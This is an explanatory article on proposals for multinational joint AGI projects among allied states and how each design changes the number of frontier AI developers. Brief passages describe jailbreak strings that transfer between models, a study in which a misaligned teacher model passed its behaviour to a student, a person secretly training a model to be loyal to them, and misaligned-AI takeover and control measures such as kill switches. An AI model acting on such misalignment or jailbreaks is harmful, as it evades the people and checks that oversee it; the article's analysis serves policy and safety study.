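# Multinational joint AGI projects among allied states

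## What a joint AGI project is and how frontier developers are counted

A joint AGI project is an organisation that several governments fund and oversee to develop advanced AI together. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as capable people, or better. Companies, mostly in the United States and China, currently build the strongest models. People who propose a joint project usually want other states to have a say in the technology, or worry that competing companies will skimp on safety. Most of the proposals are named after earlier ventures among allies: "CERN for AI" after the physics laboratory near Geneva, "Intelsat for AGI" after a satellite consortium of the 1960s, and "Airbus for AI" after the European aircraft maker.

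How a joint AGI project would change the number of independent frontier developers depends on its design. Some designs would absorb existing companies into one organisation. Others would leave the companies alone and add one more developer, and many would never build a frontier model. Distinguishing these cases requires a few definitions and a rule for counting developers.

### AGI, frontier models and lineages

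People disagree about where AGI begins. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, left out physical work and defined AGI as a system that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. By that definition, Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026, was "almost" AGI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, used a more practical test, giving six models, including Fable 5.2, tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

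The dispute doesn't matter much for counting developers, because any government that wants to build AGI has to start by building frontier models. These are general-purpose models at or near the best capability available at a given date, so a model that led the field in January can be well behind the frontier by December, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

Developers train such a model in stages. In the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data, which produces a base model. Later stages train the base model to follow instructions, write software or work through long problems. A developer may release several products from one base model. A lineage is a line of models that one developer trains from its own base models, with its own methods, data and decisions.

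Two lineages are independent to the extent that they differ in all four respects. Separate base models matter most, because whatever a base model learns tends to persist in the models built from it. But two companies with separate base models can still buy the same practice problems from the same supplier or use the same training recipe, and if that recipe rewards flattery, both will end up with models that flatter. Shared decision-making also reduces independence, because two teams that answer to one board will release, delay and test on the same judgement, however different their models are. No two lineages are fully independent, since every developer trains on much the same public internet.

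The awkward cases are models that start from another developer's work. One way to make such a model is to fine-tune open weights, which means training them further on new examples. The new developer makes its own choices only from that point on. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run, and reserves "open source" for the rarer releases that also include the training data and code. With open weights alone, the new developer cannot look up what went into the base model or repeat its training with a fault removed.

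The other shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it learns to give similar answers. Much of the model's behaviour may then come from the stronger one, even if the developer built its own base model. Developers sometimes combine the two shortcuts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published small models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own R1, so they used other companies' base models but reasoned in a similar way to R1.

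There is some evidence on how much passes from a parent model to its child. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists containing only numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too. A misaligned teacher model passed on its bad behaviour in a similar way. The effect mostly vanished when teacher and student had different base models, which is a good reason to put the base model first among the four criteria.

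However, a separate base model does not fully protect against shared weaknesses. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for strings of characters that made open-weight models comply with harmful requests, then tried the same strings on closed commercial models. The strings worked far more often on OpenAI's GPT models than on Anthropic's Claude. Zou and colleagues suspected that this was because Vicuna, an open model they had used in the search, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They did not test this guess by training a second Vicuna without those outputs, but the result is what one would expect if distillation copies weaknesses along with skills.

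A joint project that fine-tuned another developer's open weights, or distilled from a leading model, would count as a new developer because it made its own decisions, but only partly as a new lineage.

### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

The most popular name for a joint project, "CERN for AI", is uninformative because it is used for projects with quite different aims. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label. Their aims were to create a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, set up an international safety institute that tests models, secure enough computing power for Europe to compete, or build frontier models jointly.

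The counterweight is the oldest of these. CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories now called CAIRNE, has campaigned since 2018 for a *CERN for AI*, by which it means publicly owned infrastructure and research. Hoos and Irgens, two of its board members, are still pressing for it. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they complain that the Commission has taken up the phrase for initiatives that fall far short of the idea. According to *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of their argument by CESAER, an association of technical universities, they want talent, machines and long-term public money in a single centre, which spreading computing investments across the continent would not provide.

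The Commission's own scientific advisers had meanwhile used the label for a proposed European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, a facility to help academics use AI in their research, as Science|Business reported in 2024. The label's meaning has since shifted further. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, Koukoulopoulos (2026) called on scientists to build their own institution in response to OpenAI's announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

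Others want a joint project for safety research. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called for a CERN for AI, arguing that some AI safety problems need research breakthroughs that more capable systems alone are unlikely to bring. The London think tank Chatham House described a version with its own data centres and privileged access to the companies' models, which could produce tests and auditing tools that firms have little commercial reason to supply. Such a body would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would depend on the companies to tell it how those systems work. Chatham House considered this a weakness, partly because good researchers may not want to work behind the companies. An institute that studies other organizations' frontier models is not a frontier developer, so this version would not add to the count.

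The remaining proposals are to build frontier models, and they fall into two groups with opposite effects on the number of developers. *CERN for AI*, from the International Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European laboratory with a computing budget of €30–35 billion over three years. The think tank criticised earlier proposals for covering only the use of AI in science and academia, and wants an institute that can produce world-leading models of its own. If the laboratory succeeded, it would add one developer.

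The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, used the same phrase for a single international facility that would centralise frontier training runs. A separate monitoring agency would enforce the arrangement by controlling chip imports, so that only countries that had made verifiable commitments could accumulate large amounts of computing power. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage also discusses pooling frontier efforts. He compares the present state of AI to a world where every builder works alone, without the time or expertise to do the job well, because the law or mutual distrust keeps them from teaming up. He is sure that pooling deserves serious thought, but not that it is the right overall plan. Either scheme would reduce the number of frontier developers, possibly to one.

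*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives separate names to a joint body that develops frontier systems and a joint project for safety research. People still use "CERN for AI" for both, so readers have to check whether a given proposal would train frontier models. Only a project that does so can directly change the number of frontier developers.

### The counting rule

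The count itself is simple arithmetic:

*developers afterwards = developers before − developers absorbed + 1 if the joint project trains its own models near the frontier*

Absorption means that a separate lineage ends because its staff, computing power or legal permission passes to the joint project. A government that buys shares in a company, or signs a contract for access to its models, has not absorbed the company's lineage as long as the company keeps training models.

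A hypothetical world has seven frontier developers, five in a group of allied states and two in a rival state. The allies can set up an exclusive project, whose members forbid frontier development outside it. They can fund an additional developer, which trains its own models while the existing companies continue developing theirs. Or they can build a shared computing centre and rent out time on it.

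| What the allies set up | Before | Absorbed | Added | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive project that reaches the frontier | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Exclusive project that falls behind | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Additional developer that reaches the frontier | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Additional developer that falls behind | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Shared computing centre | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

An exclusive project leaves the world with a single developer only if the rival state joins and gives up its two companies as well (7 − 7 + 1 = 1). Otherwise, the allies can forbid development only on their own territory. The second row is risky for the allies because if their project does badly after they close their five companies, the only frontier developers left are the rival's.

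A project that sets up an additional developer may still leave the total unchanged. If it recruits so many engineers from one of the seven that the company stops training frontier models, the total is 7 − 1 + 1 = 7. A computing centre can also have effects that the rule leaves out. A start-up might rent time there, reach the frontier and be counted as the eighth developer, but whether that happens depends on much besides the centre.

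The rule counts organisations that make their own decisions. If the additional developer had built its model on the open weights of one of the other seven, there would be eight developers but only seven base models. For some purposes, the number of base models is the relevant figure.

### The frontier in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI lead the frontier developers. Hong reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Google belongs in the same group. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared the three companies' newest models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and called Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement, though still overrated. The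 newsletter Interconnects, in an earlier review of the 2025 market, counted four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service.

Developers of open-weight models are some months behind the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by counting the days back to when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a level Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

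Other measurements give somewhat different gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the lag at roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, where developers cannot have seen the questions. If that difference still holds, indexes based on public tests understate how far behind the followers are. Raschka cautions that the leading companies may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the gap larger than the scores suggest.

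A figure of this kind is hard to find for European models, but Raschka's numbers give a lower bound for the open ones. Because Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models, no European open-weight model was less than 93 days behind on that index. The true gap is probably much longer. Sceptics of a European catch-up laboratory describe the French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, as generations behind, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Europe can train base models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), for example, describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. The model's lineage is about as independent as possible, but it is far from the frontier, so the consortium does not count as a frontier developer.

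The definition of "near" has to be a convention, and the count is sensitive to it. With a three-month limit, Moonshot qualified on 4 November, when it released Kimi's weights at a lag of 64 days, but no longer qualified on 3 December, because a released model's lag grows by a day every day until its developer releases the next one. A six-month limit includes both Moonshot and Amazon, though Amazon only by a few days. For a joint project, a lag of up to about six months at the release of its best model seems a reasonable test. A much tighter limit would make the number of developers fluctuate with release schedules, and a much looser one would count projects that put no pressure on the leaders.

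### Why the number matters for misaligned AI

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, and the number of developers affects this risk in two conflicting ways. Having fewer developers reduces the pressure to race, since a company with six rivals close behind has a reason to skip a month of testing that a company with no rivals lacks. But if everyone depends on a single base model, any flaw its developer missed is present in every system built on it, and there is no separately trained system to check it against or switch to. The two effects depend on different counts. Racing depends on how many organisations make their own decisions and are close enough to catch up. Shared flaws depend on how many independent base models, methods and bodies of data lie behind the systems in use, so seven companies that all distil from the leader may offer less protection than three that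 do not. A joint project that fine-tuned a competitor's open weights would be about the worst option, because it would add another organisation to the race and hardly any variety.

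## Proposals for a joint project that would be the only frontier developer

Few people have worked out in detail how a joint project could become the only frontier developer. The three most notable designs treat existing companies very differently. The Multinational AGI Consortium would outlaw the companies' frontier work from the first day. Miles Brundage's "CERN for AI" would merge them gradually. "Intelsat for AGI", from the research group Forethought, would hire one or more of them and forbid the rest to compete without permission.

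### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose one institution with sole permission to develop advanced AI. Their main concern is that auditors usually test a model after a company has built it, which may be too late if the model gains dangerous abilities during training. Somebody would have to watch the training and be able to stop it. They conclude that all advanced training should happen in one secure facility, with a moratorium everywhere else.

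The moratorium would be based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers training models above a lower limit would have to report to their own governments and submit to audits. Above a higher limit, only MAGIC could train models. The suggested threshold for this ban was 10^24 operations. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times that limit. GPT-4 was already on sale in 2023, so the ban would have immediately applied to the kind of model the leading companies were building.

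Hausenloy and his co-authors don't describe how those companies would wind up their frontier work. Some of the companies' researchers might move to MAGIC, and the companies would stop developing frontier models. They could still train small models and narrow systems, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, an essay supporting the plan, says more bluntly that the aim is to take AGI development out of the hands of private firms.

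Cloud providers would do most of the enforcement. They already track large jobs for billing and to uphold their terms of service, so governments could order them to refuse any training run above the limit. Governments could also check one another's compliance. Later, members would register advanced chips and block exports of chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed outside or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, also gives MAGIC itself the task of preventing illegal development elsewhere.

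Inside the facility, scientists would work in separate compartments on machines cut off from the internet. They would undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, risk prison if they leaked secrets, and accept a ban on similar work after leaving. They would first build systems that they could prove safe and that matched existing models, which at the time meant GPT-4. They would slowly build more capable systems only after that, and would stop and wait for a breakthrough if they could not prove a system safe. Member states would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to pass on. Profits from general-purpose systems might follow.

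Such a cautious developer needs nearly every state to join. If a rival state refused to sign and still obtained enough chips, its companies would be the only ones building frontier models while MAGIC spent years building safe versions of old models.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that more research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one central team, so they consider a fallback of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction. They also expect compute to become a poorer guide to capability as algorithms improve, so they propose lowering the compute limit over time. However, a limit that keeps falling will eventually restrict research that nobody now considers dangerous.

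They don't discuss whether a ban is politically feasible or what laws it would need. They only suggest a possible sequence, in which the United States and a few other countries impose national moratoriums first and a treaty follows. They point to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But manufacturers of those chemicals had a substitute to sell, and a company that must give up general-purpose AI has no obvious equivalent.

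### Brundage's merger in four steps

Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, starts from a small coalition of willing companies and countries. His short plan has four steps:

1. Members design and build highly secure chips and data centres. The target is the highest of five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop even a capable state from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies might share a site, its power supply and its guards while keeping their own chips separate.
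2. They speed up safety research together and agree on a plan for going beyond human-level AI. Companies would try to break each other's models, outside scientists would study the most capable ones under secure conditions, and the public would have a say in how large a risk of catastrophe is acceptable.
3. They scale AI well beyond human intelligence. Only at this point would members pool computing power, engineers and trade secrets to advance one system or a small number of them.
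4. They distribute the results around the world, through remote access, weaker distilled versions and perhaps some open weights.

Brundage's reason for this order is that a merger of capabilities creates something extremely valuable to steal. He wants the locks in place first.

The number of developers would stay the same through the first two steps, because every company would still train its own models. It would fall in the third step, which no law would force the companies to take. Brundage suggests that one company commit 1% of its computing power, a second match it, the first go to 3%, and so on, so that no company takes a large commercial risk at once. Members could also sign assurance contracts, which bind the signatories only once enough others have signed. These arrangements make it easy to join but also to stop halfway. If the companies never went beyond 10%, each would keep at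 least 90% of its computing power and continue its own line of models, and the allies would have at most one additional developer.

Brundage's plan has no fixed trigger for a ban on competitors. Early on, outside states and companies could lawfully compete with the collaboration, and its members would track them through ordinary intelligence work. He leaves open whether competing would later become illegal. Smaller and slower models would be out of scope. He doesn't want to replace private companies entirely. He expects governments would have to grant special permission for some of the cooperation, since competition law makes no exception for safety.

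He would like the United States to lead from the beginning, with early roles for its closest intelligence partners and for countries that matter to chip production, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He hopes every country, including China, will eventually take part.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed design is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could buy in later, as could Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei. Very large companies could invest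 but not vote.

Voting power would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half by population, which would leave 23% for sale to later investors. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include which company gets the development contract, what constraints apply to the AI's values, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

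The allies would at first have more power than their 15% stake suggests. The United States and all eight other founders together have 67%, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block one unless other shareholders voted with the rest. But companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were excluded from the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds mark alone. The only remaining check would then be the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. Forethought's summary includes that requirement, but the voting rule in the draft treaty omits it, so an allied government would want it restored before signing.

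The summary and the treaty text also differ on the ban. In the summary, members forbid all frontier training outside the project. The treaty text is closer to a licensing system, in which members may train a model with more than 10^27 operations if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model will not be able to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. The project could change the limit as algorithms improve. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise carry out.

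An existing lab could therefore win the contract, get a licence or stay below the limit. A licensed lab would keep its own base models, methods and data, so it could continue its own line of models. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains this approach by arguing that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. Forethought isn't sure that this is technically possible. Much of AI research consists of writing software, and a model that is bad at software would hardly count as a frontier model. A lab that reached the frontier with fewer than 10^27 operations would not need a licence.

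The founders would also have physical means of restraining each other. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leadership of every founder could shut them down with a kill switch. The project would encrypt the model's weights and require six of the nine founders to agree before anyone could unlock them. One suggested method is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key as the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree five and gives each founder a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, but five are consistent with every possible key. This protects stored weights, but running the model requires an unlocked copy, so the founders would also need the kill switches.

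Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they verifiably stopped unauthorized training above the limit and refrained from attacking members. They would get a share of the profits, access to some models, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries not in good standing. The arrangement would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

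### How the designs compare

The last row shows the counting rule applied to the hypothetical world of seven frontier developers, five in allied states and two in a rival state, assuming the joint project reaches the frontier.

| | MAGIC | Brundage's "CERN for AI" | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing labs | Must stop frontier training | Merge in stages, by agreement | Win a contract, get a licence or stay below the limit |
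| States outside | Lose access to AI chips | May compete at first, under surveillance | Share in the benefits if they stop, lose AI trade if they don't |
| Trigger for the ban | More than 10^24 operations | None fixed | More than 10^27 operations without approval |
| Developers, from 7 | 1 if the rival state joins, 3 if not | 7 or 8 until labs merge, then 3, or 1 with the rival | 1 if the rival state stops, 3 if not, more if licensed labs stay at the frontier |

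Belfield describes a way to absorb companies without outlawing their work. He proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies form a partnership, which would first train one frontier model as a pilot while other projects continue. If that goes well, the partnership would build a larger computing cluster. Later, for a set period, chip makers would sell their best chips preferentially, and eventually perhaps exclusively, to the partnership. The remaining companies could join or fall behind. A joint project might begin as an additional frontier developer and become the only one several years later, so its founding documents may not settle how many developers eventually remain.

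### Does the benefit come from the monopoly?

Forethought expects most of the gains to come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and limiting the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. The argument for the monopoly is that a developer without close competitors is under less time pressure, so it can slow down when its models become dangerous, hold back military uses and concentrate on protecting one set of weights.

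The timing of a slowdown matters as well as its length. In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same proposal, the author expects far more work on safety once AI systems can do research themselves. If 1,000 people work on safety today and AI systems later do the work of 50,000, a one-month pause then would produce as much research as four years at today's pace. The author would therefore accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for the ability to stop and start development afterwards. This only makes sense if people can trust the research the AI systems do. The author thinks people could control or even pay such systems if they were imperfectly aligned but only about as capable as humans.

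However, a project can pause only for as long as its lead over the nearest competitor lasts, and merging allied companies removes only allied competitors. If the 93-day lag that Raschka measured for the best Chinese open-weight model reflects the real gap, a merged project would start with a lead of about three months.

Brundage argues that pooling the companies' computing power and secrets would lengthen the lead over China. Each company has much less than half of the relevant computing power, and new results from one company often surprise the others, which suggests that their secrets only partly overlap. Both points are reasonable, but Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists several things that could cancel the gain. China might merge its own companies, perhaps more efficiently. A single Western project would be more bureaucratic and might innovate less.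 And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China could find it politically harder to pause, even with a bigger lead.

Part of the benefit also comes from the ban rather than the joint project. If every country enforced MAGIC's moratorium, the race would end even if the facility never opened. The facility would give researchers somewhere to continue their work. Without a ban, Forethought's project would be one very well-funded competitor among several.

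Not every proposal to slow AI development calls for a single frontier developer. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, an online discussion of the plan, a defender described wider access to frontier AI as one of its protections against concentrated power. The plan would increase the number of frontier developers while limiting how fast any of them could advance. It depends on enforcement as heavily as MAGIC does, and there would be more developers to monitor.

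### Concentrated power

In its 2024 note, Forethought reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2026 proposal. Its best guess, though very uncertain, was that putting all Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

With only one project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice misconduct, such as someone secretly training a model to be loyal to them. No competitor would force the project to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The project would also work closely with the American government, which would remove another independent centre of power. A small group that wanted to seize permanent control would therefore face fewer obstacles. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single dominant project, adds that having even a few projects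 could remove quite a lot of this danger.

How serious this is compared with racing depends partly on how likely a takeover by misaligned AI seems. The 2024 note put the chance of an AI catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which it acknowledged was lower than many estimates. A reader who thinks the chance is 40% should give much more weight to reducing racing, and could accept the same list of dangers but still prefer one project.

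Forethought later proposed that a coalition of democracies run the project. Each member would fear losing power to the others and would insist on checks. It is also fairly unusual for the leader of a democracy to want authoritarian rule, so a group of democratic leaders is safer than whichever one happens to be in charge. A coalition would improve on a project run by one government, but the proposal doesn't fully answer the hardest question in the 2024 note, which is what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

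The kill switches are the best answer proposed because they don't depend on the project's good behaviour, but the author suspects that the US government would refuse them. Forethought's notes suggest instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If the United States owned half, its allies could destroy the other half, and it would still have a very large AI programme.

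Brundage wants to separate where the AI is located from who controls it. Governments and the public would help set the rules for its behaviour. Riskier decisions would need approval from more parties, and randomly chosen people might make some of them because they have no competing project to protect. He cites the real CERN as a central facility with shared control, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Belfield notes, CERN's work has no significant military use, so no member has much to gain by taking it over.

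Power could also become concentrated without a monopoly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a scenario in which AI improves extremely quickly once it can do its own research. The first project to build AGI could then become something like a world government without anyone having planned it. This is an argument for putting democratic coalitions in charge early, but it also means that a mistake in the project's constitution would be very hard to correct.

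### Slow administration and leaks

Brundage concedes that his collaboration could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He would keep its tasks narrow, leave to private companies whatever they do better, and agree in advance on how to close it down if it failed. Forethought would give the allies influence over only a few decisions and let the United States run the project from day to day. This would probably make the project faster, but the allies could check American power on fewer decisions.

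Belfield expects the United States to make decisions after consulting its partners, who could still object or withdraw. He thinks voting by consensus or simple majority could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He prefers to compare the project to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allied money and a private contractor, though he admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

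Security gets harder as membership grows, because more people from more countries know something worth stealing. Hausenloy and his co-authors find it encouraging that the Manhattan Project kept its purpose secret while employing 130,000 workers. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs is the more instructive example, because the Soviet Union was the competitor that mattered most.

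Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States, under the protection of its security agencies, and notes that the country already shares very sensitive intelligence with allies. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many states join the moratorium but allow few people into the most advanced research. Both measures would improve security, and an allied project should in any case be compared with companies as they are. Belfield ranks such a project below a national one on security but above private firms. When he wrote, none of those firms met even the third of RAND's five security levels.

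A single project could have the resources to do much better than that, but it would also be a bigger target. The 2024 Forethought note predicted that the project's weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder, and it left open which effect would be larger. Strong protection is more likely to keep the weights from criminals and small states than from China, which has the most to gain and some of the best hackers. This is a serious limitation for an exclusive project, because one successful theft by China could end its lead.

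### States that carry on

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. On these figures, a sole-developer project without the United States would leave most frontier development outside its control. A project that included the United States but not China would face a rival with about a fifth of America's computing power. Despite that large disadvantage, Chinese companies are evidently not far from the frontier.

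MAGIC would deny chips to outsiders, which works better against a state that imports them than against one with its own chip industry. Brundage expects a merged project to get more out of its computing power by absorbing ideas from around the world while leaking few of its own. He thinks China could match the West's computing power within several years, though he calls this speculative.

Forethought's proposal relies more on rewards, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership easier. An outsider that accepted the terms would gain profits and access to the project's models without funding a laboratory. One weakness is that access to a model also allows distillation. A state could remain in good standing, stay below 10^27 operations and still use the model's answers to train a fairly strong competitor. To prevent this, the project would have to restrict what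 it sold, which would make the reward for stopping frontier development less attractive.

### An inspection agency instead

Some people who fear a catastrophe within a few years think it is a mistake to call for a joint project. They would start with an international treaty banning the most dangerous kinds of AI development, then set up an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They think political will and enforcement are lacking, and that another research centre would supply neither. They also think the politically realistic kind of CERN-style project, a European laboratory trying to catch up, would do little for safety. They would support a project that combined a pause with a merger of the leading companies, which they think would be useful, but they believe the companies' leaders would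 never agree to it.

The point about mergers is persuasive, since it is easier to create a new agency than to combine companies that compete for the same staff and customers. The historical argument that red lines come before institutions is less persuasive. Its example is the nuclear regime, but the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, examined how the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons handled Iran, Syria and Russia, and found problems with inspection that any AI inspectorate would have to plan for. Hausenloy and his co-authors would also object that an inspector who tests a finished model may arrive too late. That objection doesn't apply to inspectors who monitor data centres and can halt a training run, and MAGIC would need such inspectors anyway to enforce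 its moratorium.

An exclusive project therefore can't replace an inspectorate, which could exist without it. Belfield wants both, and described them as reinforcing institutions in a research proposal to the Future of Life Institute. The order in which they are created affects the number of developers. If the inspectorate came first, every compliant company could stay in business, and governments could decide later whether a merger was worth the trouble.

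### Would states agree?

A draft treaty can specify what members would be obliged to do, down to the size of training run that needs permission, without showing that any government would sign it. Hausenloy and his co-authors set that question aside. In describing his four steps, Brundage assumes that several major companies and governments already want to take them, which he calls "a big assumption". Forethought puts political feasibility first among its aims and gives the United States a majority for that reason, but it says many of the threats it imagines allies using to bring Washington in are far outside what is likely today. The proposal's author has also become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to get AI aligned.

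Belfield compared private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranked the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, but they fit the general pattern that there is less evidence states would accept an exclusive project when it would bring greater change.

The idea has some support inside the industry. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies agreed to one, and he replied, "I think so." *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his remarks from Robert Wright's newsletter. Hassabis said he had long hoped that, as AGI came close, the best scientists would complete the final steps together in something like an international CERN, with philosophers,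 economists and the rest of society involved. Wright pointed out that a conditional pause is easy to endorse, since nobody expects all the competitors to agree soon. Hassabis also said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. If he is right, a coalition of democracies that adopted Forethought's treaty in full would still need China's consent before slowing down did any good.

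## Proposals for one more developer, built by Europe or by middle powers

A joint project that only adds a developer needs much less agreement than an exclusive one. No company has to stop training models, no rival state has to sign a treaty, and the United States can stay out. But its founders start far behind the frontier and have to catch up.

Two groups have worked out in some detail how they would try to build another AGI developer. The Centre for Future Generations wants a European laboratory with a few outside partners. A group of 29 researchers and policy specialists, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Holger Hoos, wants a partnership of middle powers, meaning states with real AI resources that cannot match the United States or China on their own. Two other proposals, one from a Canadian think tank and one from Hoos and his colleague Morten Irgens, deal more with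 the institution than with the model it would build.

### A European laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations described its "CERN for AI" in two reports. The first, published in 2024 under the name International Center for Future Generations, covers the budget, the machines and the research strategy. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) works out the mission, the legal form and the rules for membership.

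The laboratory's mission is to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and to speed up useful applications. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to help Europe's economy and security from its first day. They also want it to be able to advance the most capable systems in the world, though perhaps not at the start, so it might not add to the number of frontier developers in its early years.

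The 2024 report advises against trying to beat American companies using the same methods, because those companies have more experience, better infrastructure and years of unpublished improvements. The laboratory would instead run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches. The report argues that private companies mostly copy one another, so their approaches are likely to share the same weaknesses. One candidate programme would build systems with a mathematical proof that they stay within set limits. Another would study mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained model do.

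If that is right, a laboratory using unusual methods would add more variety than another company using the standard ones. But it would also be less likely to reach the frontier, since some methods are neglected because they have worked less well so far.

Whether the laboratory trained its own base models would depend on what other developers released. The 2024 report says that if open-weight models kept up with closed ones, building everything from scratch would mostly duplicate work, so the laboratory should put more effort into improving and applying the open models. It would still train some models from scratch to test new ideas. If publishing the weights of new models became too dangerous, for example because the models could help design bioweapons, the laboratory would have to train the next generation itself.

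The best open-weight model is about three months behind the leaders, so the first scenario is fairly close to the present. A laboratory that followed this advice today would do much of its work on another developer's base model, so its models would be only partly a new lineage. The best available base model is also Chinese, which is awkward for a project meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI.

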